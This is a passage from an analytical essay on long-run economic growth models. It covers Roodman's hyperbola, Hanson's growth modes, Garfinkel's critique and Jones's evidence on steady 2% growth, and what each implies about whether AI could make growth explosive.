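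The model predicted output in 1820 from data up to 1700. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so the chance of a miss at least that large in either direction was about 0.1. One such miss among 14 dates would mean little, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model's data by then included the earlier surprises. If the model were right, the chance of three consecutive results that high anywhere among the 14 dates would be at most about 1 in 80. Output at all four dates from 1990 onwards was low relative to the simulations. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

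The next table shows the same pattern in growth rates. The middle column shows actual GWP growth in Roodman's data. The last column shows the growth his preferred equation gives, without random shocks, when it starts from actual output at the beginning of each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
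| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 1970–1990 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2010 | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 7.4% |

The curve's growth rate is too low for the century before 1970 and too high after 1990. It matches actual growth from 1970 to 1990 only because the curve's rising rate crosses the flat actual rate in those years. Actual growth was fastest in the 1960s, at 5% a year, and has not returned to that rate since. If growth were hyperbolic, the time left until output became infinite would shorten by one year every year. With growth steady at 3.5% in recent decades and B = 0.55, the time left has stayed at about 52 years since the 1970s.

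The equation fits income per person even less well. When Roodman fitted it to GWP per person, he estimated B at 1.7, and the typical simulated history reached infinite income before 6600 BCE. Income stayed almost flat for thousands of years and then rose steeply, and an equation with one variable cannot produce both. The close fit to total output is partly a fit to population, which dominates the early figures.

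### Falling birth rates

Davidson attributes the shortfall to falling birth rates. The accelerating models assume that more output leads to more people. From about 1880, families in the industrialised countries had fewer children as they grew richer, and the rest of the world later followed. Worldwide, average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. Extra output still makes people richer and better educated but no longer increases their number, which breaks Kremer's loop. Capital and technology can still build on each other, but under realistic assumptions the feedback between them is too weak to keep growth accelerating. Davidson concludes that recent growth is not evidence against the models, because it occurred under conditions they were never meant to cover.

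This explanation is not ad hoc. The fall in birth rates is well documented independently of GDP, and Ronald Lee, whose work Kremer built on, had already included falling fertility in a growth model in 1988. In later models by Charles Jones and by Oded Galor and David Weil, population growth slows once an economy becomes rich enough or technology advances fast enough, producing a long acceleration followed by steady growth. The timing also fits for the world as a whole, since population growth and output growth both peaked in the 1960s.

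The timing fits less well for the rich countries. Birth rates there began to fall around 1880, yet world output grew much faster than the curve for most of the next 90 years. Some of that growth came from poorer countries, where population was still rising quickly, and some from countries catching up with the leaders. The starting date for the explanation depends on whether most useful ideas come from the richest countries or from everywhere.

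The direct effect of fewer births is also small. World population grew by about 1.9% a year in the 1960s and 1.1% in the 2010s. If it had kept to the earlier rate and nothing else had changed, output would have grown about 0.8 points faster in the 2010s, only a fifth of the gap between actual growth and the curve. The rest of the explanation depends on the ideas the missing people would have had and the still larger populations those ideas would have supported. Nobody can measure either. A further difficulty, which Roodman notes, is that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but income per person kept growing at a fairly steady 1.7% or so. A defender of the theory can reply that the number of researchers continued to grow quickly and that Americans also use foreign ideas. Both points are reasonable, but they make population a poorer guide to the number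 of ideas.

Falling birth rates therefore support Kremer's theory as an account of the past but undermine the forecast based on it. The 2043 date depends on growth still responding to the level of output as it did when richer societies had more children. Davidson accepts this. He does not think the accelerating models give any reason, beyond the historical data themselves, to expect growth to speed up this century if nothing replaces the broken link between higher output and population growth. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace it, because extra output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Roodman's estimate of B cannot show when such systems will exist, or whether an economy that depended on them would accelerate at the same pace as one that depended on people.

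## Fitting a few sudden changes of growth rate instead

Two decades before Roodman's paper, the economist Robin Hanson fitted the alternative that Roodman did not test, a succession of constant growth rates. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until 2000) divides economic history into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled at regular intervals within each mode, and it doubled more than a hundred times as fast under farming as under hunting, and more than a hundred times as fast again under industry.

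### Hunting, farming and industry

In Hanson's simplest version, world output is the sum of several sectors that each grow at a constant rate. Suppose an old sector grows by 0.1% a year and a new one by 4%. While the new sector makes up 1% of the economy, total growth is only 0.14%. About 120 years later, the new sector makes up half the economy and total growth is about 2%. After another 120 years, it makes up 99% and total growth is close to 4%. Total growth therefore rises for more than two centuries even though each sector's growth rate stays constant.

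Hanson fitted the model to De Long's preferred series, the one that multiplies growth since 1800 by four, after replacing its oldest population figures with newer ones. Three sectors gave a visibly poor fit, so he used four. The extra sector, which doubles every 58 years, was hard to interpret and seemed to be there only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough. He therefore tried a second version, with three sectors and a more flexible way of combining them:

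C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new sectors, and a larger a makes the switch between them more sudden. With a = 1 the formula is simple addition. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the switch to industry, which he thinks complemented farming.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doublings of output, simple sum | Doubling time, flexible version | Doublings of output, flexible version |
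|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 8.7 | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 860 years | 7.5 | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Unexplained | 58 years | 3.2 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | More than 6.3 | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 |

For hunting and farming, the number of doublings is how long the mode dominated divided by its doubling time. In the simple sum, farming dominated from 4700 BCE to 1730, which is 6,430 years, or 7.5 doublings of 860 years each. Both versions have an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004.

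The figures for the hunting era rest on very little evidence. Hanson took his estimate of about 10,000 people in two million BCE from a genetic study, and the usual figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million. That 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings in 1.99 million years, or one every 230,000 years, without any curve fitting. Roodman objects that the genetic study estimated only the breeding population from which modern humans descend, and that other people may have been alive then. He also found an apparent mistake in Hanson's only figure between those two dates, half a million people around 750,000 BCE. Multiplying the density and land area in the original source gives 9.65 million, more than the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE. Roodman kept an older set of guesses, which starts with 125,000 people in one million BCE. With those figures the doubling time is still about 200,000 years, but the hunting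 era contains only five doublings because the series starts later.

Taken literally, the simple sum also implies that every sector has existed from the start. If industry has always doubled every 15 years, then in the year 1 it was 127 doublings smaller than in 1903 and was worth far less than a billionth of a cent. Roodman objects that the model describes growth as a function of the date and does not explain how the state of the economy produces the next change. Hanson suggests such an explanation but does not build it into the equations. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or the number of chances to discover one may rise with the size of the economy.

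### How fast the next mode would be

To extrapolate, Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble earlier ones in how much the doubling time shrinks and how much output grows beforehand. The flexible version, which he prefers, gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 70-million-fold in a year.

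The precision depends on which version is used. In the simple sum, the next doubling time is 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past change repeats itself. The two longest values come from treating the unexplained 58-year sector as a mode. A doubling time of four years means growth of 19% a year, which would not count as explosive by Davidson's definition. The two versions fit the record almost equally well, so the fit does little to settle whether a new mode's doubling time would be weeks or years. Hanson's published estimates moved over a similar range. His June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. The abstract of the final paper gives a doubling time measured in days, though Hanson writes there that the evidence only "weakly suggests" it.

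His dates are even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the flexible version puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996, but no transition happened in either year. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. He also treated the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times over 550 million years, as an earlier mode. That moves the date to 2072 or 2120.

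Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict output in 2000. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold in his series. The flexible version predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020, though its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time hardly changed. Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates, but forecasting whether growth will jump this century requires the date.

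### Garfinkel's case for a few shifts

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argues that the record supports a phase transition at least as well as it supports continuous acceleration. He uses "phase transition" to mean that something removed a barrier to growth around the Industrial Revolution. He fitted the superexponential equation to population data beginning in 10,000 BCE and added the later dates one at a time. His estimate of B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for constant growth.

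The result changes if longer intervals count for more, which is reasonable because some intervals last thousands of years and others a few decades. B is then significantly above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of the very slow growth recorded between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that interval, B is again indistinguishable from zero until about the Industrial Revolution. The interval ends with the doubtful population figure for 5000 BCE, so Garfinkel puts little weight on the regressions either way.

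He also argues that fitting the equation to the whole record cannot distinguish between the two views. If an economy did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by 2% a year, the same regression would give a B above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once. The regression mainly shows that growth is faster now than it used to be, which everyone accepts.

Garfinkel is sympathetic to the idea of a phase transition mostly because economic historians usually describe the Industrial Revolution as a break. It began in a small part of north-western Europe, while China, with something like 30 times Britain's population, made little technical progress in the same period. That is surprising if larger populations produce more ideas. Garfinkel also thinks coal removed a soft ceiling on growth, because farming societies had drawn nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed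 to animals or burned. Barriers unrelated to population can matter a great deal in modern countries too. For example, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history.

Christiano was unconvinced by the list of differences between farming and industrial societies. He replied that if many separate factors drive growth, it should change gradually unless something makes those factors change together. Garfinkel answered that historians do link them. In Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines encouraged further research. Christiano also thinks a gap of a few centuries between Europe and China is unremarkable, because 500 years is a normal random fluctuation for economies that took many centuries to double.

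### Roodman's replies

In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. His first objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested B = 1, the value in Kremer's simplest theory. Growth accelerates with any B above zero, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism and said that, with perfect data, he would consider the theory consistent with the record up to 1700 if the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5. His interval for B reaches about 0.5, so the data rule out Kremer's simplest version but barely conflict with Roodman's.

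Roodman also objected that nobody can say how well a curve fits without a model of the errors. Without one, a researcher could fit the outline of the Manhattan skyline to world population and call every discrepancy an error. The usual tests assume that the errors are independent. If a curve runs below the data for 50 years in a row, its errors are clearly related, and the curve probably has the wrong shape. Kremer had tested whether the errors in his regressions were independent, but Garfinkel's example of an economy that starts growing in 1700 would fail such a test. Garfinkel replied that better statistics would not help much with such unreliable data, and that results deserve little weight if they depend on the choice of method.

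The same objection applies to Hanson's comparison. He fitted his hyperbola as a smooth function of time, without the accumulating shocks that Roodman later added, so its 10% error is not a fair measure of Roodman's model. Hanson also reports that the remaining errors in his own model come mainly from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring errors are related. His 54 data points therefore contain much less information than 54 independent ones.

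Finally, Roodman pointed out that growth modes do not rule out an explosion. Suppose each mode lasts eight doublings and is about 180 times as fast as the last, roughly the pattern in Hanson's flexible version. A mode with a two-week doubling time would last 16 weeks, the next 15 hours and the one after that five minutes. The total time is finite, so output would again become infinite at a definite date. Cold Takes argues that replacing continuous acceleration with growth modes would weaken the historical argument for explosive growth this century but leave its conclusion about right. It also concedes that there is no strong reason to expect modes to follow a regular pattern, and Roodman's argument depends on that regularity.

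Garfinkel agreed in part. He wrote that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%, though lower than if growth had accelerated continuously. He gave no deadline, so a forecaster could accept his figure and still expect no jump for thousands of years.

### Simplicity and the number of parameters

A curve with more adjustable parameters will usually fit better even if it is wrong. Hanson's two versions each have eight parameters, while a simple hyperbola has three. Christiano argued that the prior probability of "three exponentials" has to be shared among all possible combinations of dates and growth rates, so any particular combination starts out less likely than a particular curve from a simpler family. He added that three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, and that those are the best data available.

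If the errors were independent, the gap between 10% and less than 2% would easily outweigh a penalty for five extra parameters. But the errors are related and the data include invented points, so nobody knows how large the penalty should be. Another participant in the exchange found the argument from simplicity only mildly persuasive, because evidence about how similar systems grow could easily outweigh it. When something's growth rate has recently risen a lot, a hyperbola is often the simplest acceptable fit, but Garfinkel suspects that it usually predicts badly because the rise was a one-off change.

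Christiano then accused Garfinkel of inconsistency for dismissing the population figures while relying on historians' belief in separate revolutions. He argued that this belief comes partly from the same sort of guesswork as the figures. Garfinkel called this a good and fair point, though he thought the historians had more to go on than estimates of world output.

The parameter count matters less for the alternative to continuous acceleration that Garfinkel finds most likely. He doubts that growth before the modern era followed clean exponentials. He thinks growth in each era was probably irregular, with surges and declines below a rough upper limit on how fast that kind of society could grow. This view fits the isolated bursts in the radiocarbon evidence and the many prosperous periods that later faded, such as Song-dynasty China, but it makes few testable predictions. Christiano pointed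 out that if revolutions are unexplained and come at unpredictable times, a forecaster can say little more than "sometimes acceleration happens, maybe it will happen soon?" Garfinkel replied that such ignorance might be the correct position.

### What two transitions can say

For a forecaster who accepts that growth has jumped twice, with farming and with industry, the estimated chance of another jump by 2100 depends on what counts as one opportunity for a jump. Participants in the exchange below Garfinkel's post identified this as a source of their disagreement. Christiano expects an acceleration after a certain number of doublings of output, while Garfinkel's regressions treat each year alike.

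This illustrative calculation assumes that jumps happen at random at a constant average rate, and compares measuring that rate per year with measuring it per doubling of output. There were two jumps in about 12,000 years, or one per 6,000 years. Hanson's two versions average just over eight doublings per mode for hunting and farming, so the calculation uses one jump per eight doublings. At 3% growth, output doubles every 23 years, or 3.2 times between 2026 and 2100.

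| | Clock in years | Clock in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | 2 jumps in 12,000 years | 2 jumps in 16 doublings |
| Time left until 2100 | 74 years | 3.2 doublings |
| Chance of another jump by 2100 | About 1% | About one in three |
| 95% range, given only two past jumps | 0.15% to 4% | 5% to 76% |

The last row shows that two events are too few to estimate an average rate precisely, even for a forecaster who is certain which clock is right. The choice of clock still matters more than this uncertainty, because the two ranges do not overlap.

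Eight doublings per jump is a reasonable average but not a firm one. Roodman's series contains 15.5 doublings between 10,000 BCE and 2019, or just under eight per jump. But in Hanson's flexible version, the industrial mode has already lasted more than nine doublings without a new mode replacing it. Counting all three modes from two million BCE gives two jumps in about 26 doublings, which lowers the chance of another jump by 2100 to about one in five. Measuring the time between jumps in years instead of doublings makes the estimate far more sensitive to the starting date, since two jumps in two million years would put the chance below one in 10,000.

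That sensitivity is a problem for the clock in years. If the chance of a jump had been one in 6,000 every year since two million BCE, hunting would have been very unlikely to last as long as it did. Someone who prefers this clock has to argue that conditions were different before farming, perhaps because humans were still evolving or the climate was unsuitable. Garfinkel suspects that evolution and climate explain most of the changes in population before agriculture, which would support that argument.

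The two jumps enclose only one complete interval, the farming era, which lasted about 6,500 years and seven or eight doublings. One interval can't show whether the time between jumps is better measured in years or in doublings. Hunting and farming lasted for similar numbers of doublings but very different numbers of years, which seems to favor doublings, but the count for hunting depends on where the series begins, and the older population guesses reduce it from nearly nine to five.

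Choosing between them requires a theory of what causes the jumps. If they come from discoveries, and a larger economy makes more attempts, then the clock should run with the size of the economy, as Hanson suggests. If they depend on rare accidents of geography or politics, years may be the better measure. Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution could have come much later if the Americas had not existed, because New World crops and trade contributed to the growth that preceded it. Both clocks assume that a faster mode exists, and the past direction of change does not settle whether one does. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, noted that three shifts in the same direction would not reach even a lenient standard of statistical significance. If each shift were equally likely to speed growth up or slow it down, all three would speed it up one time in eight.

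### Where the curves differ

Over the whole record, both families of curves show growth becoming much faster as the economy got larger, and they differ mainly in how that increase was spread out. In Hanson's flexible version, growth became 2^7.9 times faster after 8.9 doublings of output and 2^7.2 times faster after another 7.6. Dividing the exponents by the doublings gives 0.89 and 0.95, so a smooth hyperbola drawn through his steps would have a B of about 0.9, between Roodman's 0.55 and Kremer's 1.22.

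Within the historical record, the two models disagree most about the farming era. With B = 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about 17-fold over 7.5 doublings, whereas in Hanson's model it stays constant. Accurate figures could easily distinguish the two. Garfinkel's regressions show that the available figures, taken at face value, lean towards a constant rate, but McEvedy and Jones partly guessed those same figures.

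The data improve after 1500, but the predictions become harder to tell apart. A new sector growing inside an old economy produces two centuries or more of rising growth rates, which looks much like a hyperbola. Garfinkel adds that a real transition need not follow the sum of two exponentials, since new methods spread unevenly between countries. A poor fit to Hanson's equation after 1500 is therefore weak evidence against a phase transition.

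A constant growth rate fits the data since about 1950 better than Roodman's curve does, unless falling birth rates explain why growth fell short of the curve. But Hanson's preferred version did not predict steady growth either. It puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when growth should have been about 5.7% a year, halfway between the farming and industrial rates, and still rising. Actual growth in the 2010s was 3.6%, or about 4.3% with De Long's adjustment for new goods. The simple sum, with its 15-year doubling time, implies a steadier 4.7%, which is closer to the actual rate.

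The forecasts diverge much more after the data end. Roodman's curve reaches infinity around 2047. If the industrial mode continues at 3% a year, output in 2100 will be about nine times what it was in 2026. If a new mode begins before then, growth could be 19% a year or fast enough to double output in two weeks, depending on which of Hanson's nearly equal fits is used. Another commenter on Garfinkel's post proposed treating the Industrial Revolution as a burst of unusually important inventions that will run out, in which case growth eventually falls towards zero.

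Perfect records of the farming era would show whether growth accelerated before 1500, and so whether Kremer's theory explains the Industrial Revolution. But we would still not know whether falling birth rates have permanently stopped the acceleration, or whether a third jump will come in 50 years or 5,000. That depends on what causes growth to change, and several causes can produce the same growth curve up to the present.

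## What 150 years of steady growth can and cannot show

Sceptics of explosive growth can make their case without the ancient data. GDP per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year since about 1870. Economists usually treat the US as the frontier economy, meaning a country that already uses the best available technology and so cannot grow by copying others. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) puts the average at 2.03% a year between 1870 and 2007. Growth rose to 2.5% from 1950 to 1973 and fell to 1.8% from 1973 to 1995, but no change lasted. In the Great Depression, GDP per person fell by nearly 20% in four years, but by 1939 it had passed its previous peak.

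In a 1995 paper, Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US income since 1880 and extended it to 1987. The forecast would have missed by only about 5%. The result depends partly on the dates. In Jones's later figures, growth averaged 1.76% from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007, so a forecaster who extended the earlier average would have put income in 2007 about 30% too low. That is still a small error for a 78-year forecast of something that grew more than fivefold. Davidson notes that the trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

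Over the same 150 years, Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Several of these were general-purpose technologies, used across most of the economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's conclusion that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. Computing is the hardest case for anyone who expects AI to be different. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion. Computers have also automated production tasks and helped researchers, as another economist, Benjamin Jones, points out in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, but growth has not accelerated.

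### Electricity and computers in the statistics

New technologies can take decades to affect productivity. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, and about 50 years later electricity had transformed factories and cities, though many factories had not finished converting. Rinehart (2026), in US Senate testimony that draws on the economic historian Paul David, dates the end of that transition to the 1940s.

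The computing boom is easier to measure. The table shows Charles Jones's figures for US private business. His measure of TFP growth includes growth from the extra capital that technology attracts. The last column shows ordinary TFP growth, which is his figure multiplied by two-thirds, roughly labour's share of income.

| Period | Growth of output per hour | TFP growth, Jones's measure | Ordinary TFP growth |
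|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 1973–1990 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 1990–1995 | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1995–2000 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| 2007–2013 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Ordinary TFP growth rose by about one percentage point in the mid-1990s and later fell most of the way back. Computing may not have caused the whole rise, since the table shows only that the two coincided. One extra point of growth for 12 years makes an economy about 13% larger than it would otherwise have been, but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. The boom is harder to see in GDP per person, which grew by 2.13% a year from 1995 to 2007, only 0.3 percentage points faster than in the preceding 22 years.

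The slowdown probably began before the 2008 financial crisis. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones reports that TFP growth in private business fell from 1.1% a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6% afterwards. The fall was larger in manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure, from 1.6% to 0.4%. This is evidence against the explanation, which some economists suspect, that the statistics miss the value of free online services.

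These delays weaken any conclusion drawn from AI's absence from the growth figures so far. If AI follows the same pattern as electricity, its main effects could be decades away. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) similarly objects that the data sources in Charles Jones's recent work end between 2017 and 2023, before AI was used widely enough to affect them much. The delays are a better argument against a boom in the next ten years than against one later in the century.

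### Two explanations for the same 2%

One explanation is that steady growth is a lasting pattern that new technologies sustain. As improvements to old technologies run out, a new general-purpose technology arrives every few decades and replaces their contribution to growth. Charles Jones suggests that this may have kept growth at 2% for so long, and that AI could be the latest technology to postpone a slowdown. On this view, AI could be as important as electricity and still leave the growth rate unchanged.

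The other explanation is that opposing forces have happened to balance at 2%. Research effort has grown greatly, but each further improvement has required more of it. The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Charles Jones points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) that if improvements had stayed equally easy to find, 18 times the effort would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast. Instead, it grew by a steady 35% a year.

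Chips are one of the easier fields. Jones estimates that each doubling of chip density raises the research needed for the next doubling by about 15%. For the US economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity multiplies the research needed for a further 1% improvement by about eight, and corn and soybeans are harder still.

The estimate for the whole economy implies that research effort must grow three times as fast as productivity to keep productivity growth constant. Jones attributes about 1.3 points of annual US growth to TFP, so research effort would need to grow by about 4% a year. The number of researchers in the US, the European Union and Japan grew at close to that rate from 1981 to 2002, by between 3.2% and 3.7% a year. This growth then slowed in all three, to 2.1% in the US and 0.5% in Japan, which may be one reason productivity growth has slowed recently.

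Jones (2023) also divides US growth since the 1950s into its sources.

| Source of growth in GDP per person | Points a year | Why it may not last |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | Years of schooling have nearly stopped rising |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot rise forever |
| A larger share of resources spent on research | 0.7 | The share cannot rise forever |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 | The gains end once the barriers have gone |
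| Population growth | 0.3 | Birth rates are falling |

The fourth row includes the removal of barriers to women and minorities. White men made up 94% of US doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60% in 2010. In Jones's theory, only the source of growth in the last row can continue indefinitely, and only while the population keeps growing. He concludes that 85% of recent growth came from temporary sources and that long-run growth might be closer to 0.3% than 2%. He warns that the contribution of research is less certain than the exact figures suggest.

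If Jones is right, extending the 2% line assumes that something will replace the sources of growth that are running out. AI might do so. If growth without AI fell to 1% a year and AI added another percentage point, total growth would stay at 2%. A sceptic could then say that AI had changed nothing, even though it accounted for half of all growth. Forecasts of the growth AI will add can therefore differ from forecasts of total growth by more than they appear to.

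Under the same theory, automating research could upset the balance. The supply of human researchers grows slowly, but firms could run more AI systems by buying more computers. If AI allowed effective research effort to grow by 12% a year instead of 4%, productivity growth would eventually triple to about 4%. This assumes that machines can fully replace researchers, including in experiments that take time to run. Benjamin Jones doubts this, because new theories need new data. If an AI system needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people to build one.

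### Whether ideas are really harder to find

Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from productivity growth, so anything else that reduced growth would look like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to measure ideas separately from growth, using patents. They linked patents to confidential Census Bureau records on all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Their data show the familiar pattern of flat growth in sales per worker while research spending tripled.

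Patents per dollar of research spending rose. They fell among publicly traded firms, which many earlier studies relied on, but those firms account for a shrinking share of patents. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and about 4.8% more by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken. But the productivity growth that patents could not account for declined, perhaps because firms now benefit less from one another's ideas.

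Patents are an imperfect measure of new ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find. The steady link between patents and productivity makes it less likely that patents have become worthless, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of unpatented ideas.

This result matters for AI because it suggests a different obstacle to faster growth. If discoveries are becoming harder, many automated researchers could compensate by making more attempts. If discoveries are as easy as ever and something else, such as regulation or weak competition, is reducing their effect on the economy, more automated research would help less. Both accounts treat the steady 2% growth as the result of opposing forces, but they disagree about what would change it.

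### A forecaster in 1750

A growth rate that has long been steady can still change. Suppose a forecaster in 1750 had wanted to predict average income in the West (Western Europe and the United States) in 1900. Nobody had GDP figures then, but Charles Jones (2015) gives Maddison's later estimates. Income per person grew about 0.15% a year, from $780 in 1500 to $1,240 in 1820, in 1990 dollars. At that rate, income would have been about $1,120 in 1750 and $1,390 in 1900. Maddison's estimate for 1900 is $3,350, about 2.4 times the forecast.

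The gap is larger for total output because population growth also sped up. The same calculation with the world figures in De Long's *The Reality of Economic Growth* gives a forecast for 1900 of about a quarter of the actual figure.

The early income figures are partly assumptions, but even if income had grown twice as fast before 1750 as these figures imply, actual income in 1900 would still have been nearly double the forecast. The calculation also favours the forecaster by including growth between 1750 and 1820, which nobody in 1750 could have observed.

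A forecaster in 1750 had centuries of slow growth to rely on, a longer steady record than the one since 1870. Extending the average growth rate of those centuries would still have missed the acceleration that followed. However, 1750 is an example chosen with hindsight, and the same method would have worked well in 1000, 1500 or 1870. Extending the recent average usually gives a good forecast, but it fails when the growth rate changes permanently.

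### A forecaster in 1960

People who extrapolated accelerating growth did no better. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an early attempt by the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s, Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, treated this as a general law of accelerating progress, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Von Foerster's 1960 population curve had a similar end date, but population growth has slowed since the late 1960s.

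A forecaster in 1960 could have applied the accelerating equation to world output, which had grown by about 4.8% a year in the 1950s. With Roodman's B of 0.55, output would have grown about 17-fold by 1990, its growth rate would have passed 30% a year around 1992, and output would have become infinite in 1998. With a B of 1, closer to what von Foerster and Kremer found for population, output would have become infinite in 1981. World output actually grew a little over threefold between 1960 and 1990. Growth fell short of these projections at least partly because richer families had fewer children.

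| Forecast | Method | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western income per person in 1900, from 1750 | Steady growth | 1.2 times the 1750 level | 3.0 times |
| US income per person in 2007, from 1929 | Steady growth | 3.9 times the 1929 level | 5.6 times |
| World output in 1990, from 1960 | Steady growth | 4.1 times the 1960 level | 3.2 times |
| World output in 1990, from 1960 | Accelerating growth, B = 0.55 | 17 times the 1960 level | 3.2 times |

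A simpler extrapolation fails even earlier. Davidson notes that in Roodman's data, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, or one-thirteenth as long. If the third had been shorter by the same factor, it would have taken about 40 years and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s, but it had not done so by 1960.

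Both forecasters assumed that whatever had determined growth in the past would continue to do so. The 1750 forecaster needed to foresee industrialisation, and the 1960 forecaster needed to foresee the fall in birth rates. Neither could have predicted these changes by fitting the past growth figures more carefully.

### Measuring how far growth can jump

Even if the growth rate can change, a rise to 30% might be too large to take seriously. Benjamin Jones accepts that growth accelerated greatly in the nineteenth century but rejects the argument that because growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it could do so again. The ratio depends on the starting rate. If growth had been 0.03% before, the same history would show a hundredfold rise, and if it had been zero, the ratio would be infinite. In percentage points, the rise is about 3 in all three cases, and a rise of nearly 30 has no precedent.

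He also points out that at 30% annual growth, incomes would rise roughly 1,000-fold in 25 years, whereas US income today is only about 100 times the minimum needed to stay alive. He adds that firms would have to replace most of their equipment every few years, and that owners of outdated assets and workers with outdated skills would try to stop them.

Davidson replied with an imagined debate in 1600. One economist says growth of 3% is possible because growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%. The other answers that growth has only risen by about 0.3 percentage points, and that doubling the economy in 25 years would be absurd. The second economist would have been wrong. Davidson agreed that a brief period of stagnation could make the ratio between growth rates arbitrarily large, and proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output.

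He also argued that very large gains may require less new infrastructure than Benjamin Jones suggests. Average world income is about $10,000, while some people already consume over $1 million a year. If AI let everyone live like them, output per person would rise 100-fold, which takes about 18 years at 30% growth. But that lifestyle includes large houses and well-located land, which AI cannot easily supply to everyone.

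Davidson's example shows that an unprecedented rise in growth can still happen, but not that one is likely, because he chose a date before an acceleration. An economist who made the same tenfold argument in 1960 would have been wrong so far. Davidson offers the example only as a reason not to immediately dismiss 30% growth.

### Which past cases resemble AI

A forecaster who relies on past cases first has to choose a reference class, the set of cases that count as comparable. If AI belongs with electricity and computers, the natural forecast is 2% growth. In an earlier abstract of his 2026 paper, Charles Jones writes that AI is in some sense just the latest general-purpose technology, but that a case can also be made that "this time is different" because AI automates intelligence itself.

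There are few general-purpose technologies. Jones's February 2026 slides list five: electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. Even if each had had a one-in-five chance of permanently speeding up growth, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that none of them did. The five are also not fully independent cases, since the internet and smartphones depend on semiconductors.

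A record that begins in 1870 also leaves out the arrival of steam power, the one general-purpose technology that came with a lasting acceleration in growth. Western growth in income per person rose from about 0.15% a year before 1820 to 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, though economic historians disagree about how much of that rise steam explains. Jones (2023) includes the steam engine among the technologies that did not accelerate growth in the past 150 years, but steam power was already spreading before 1870.

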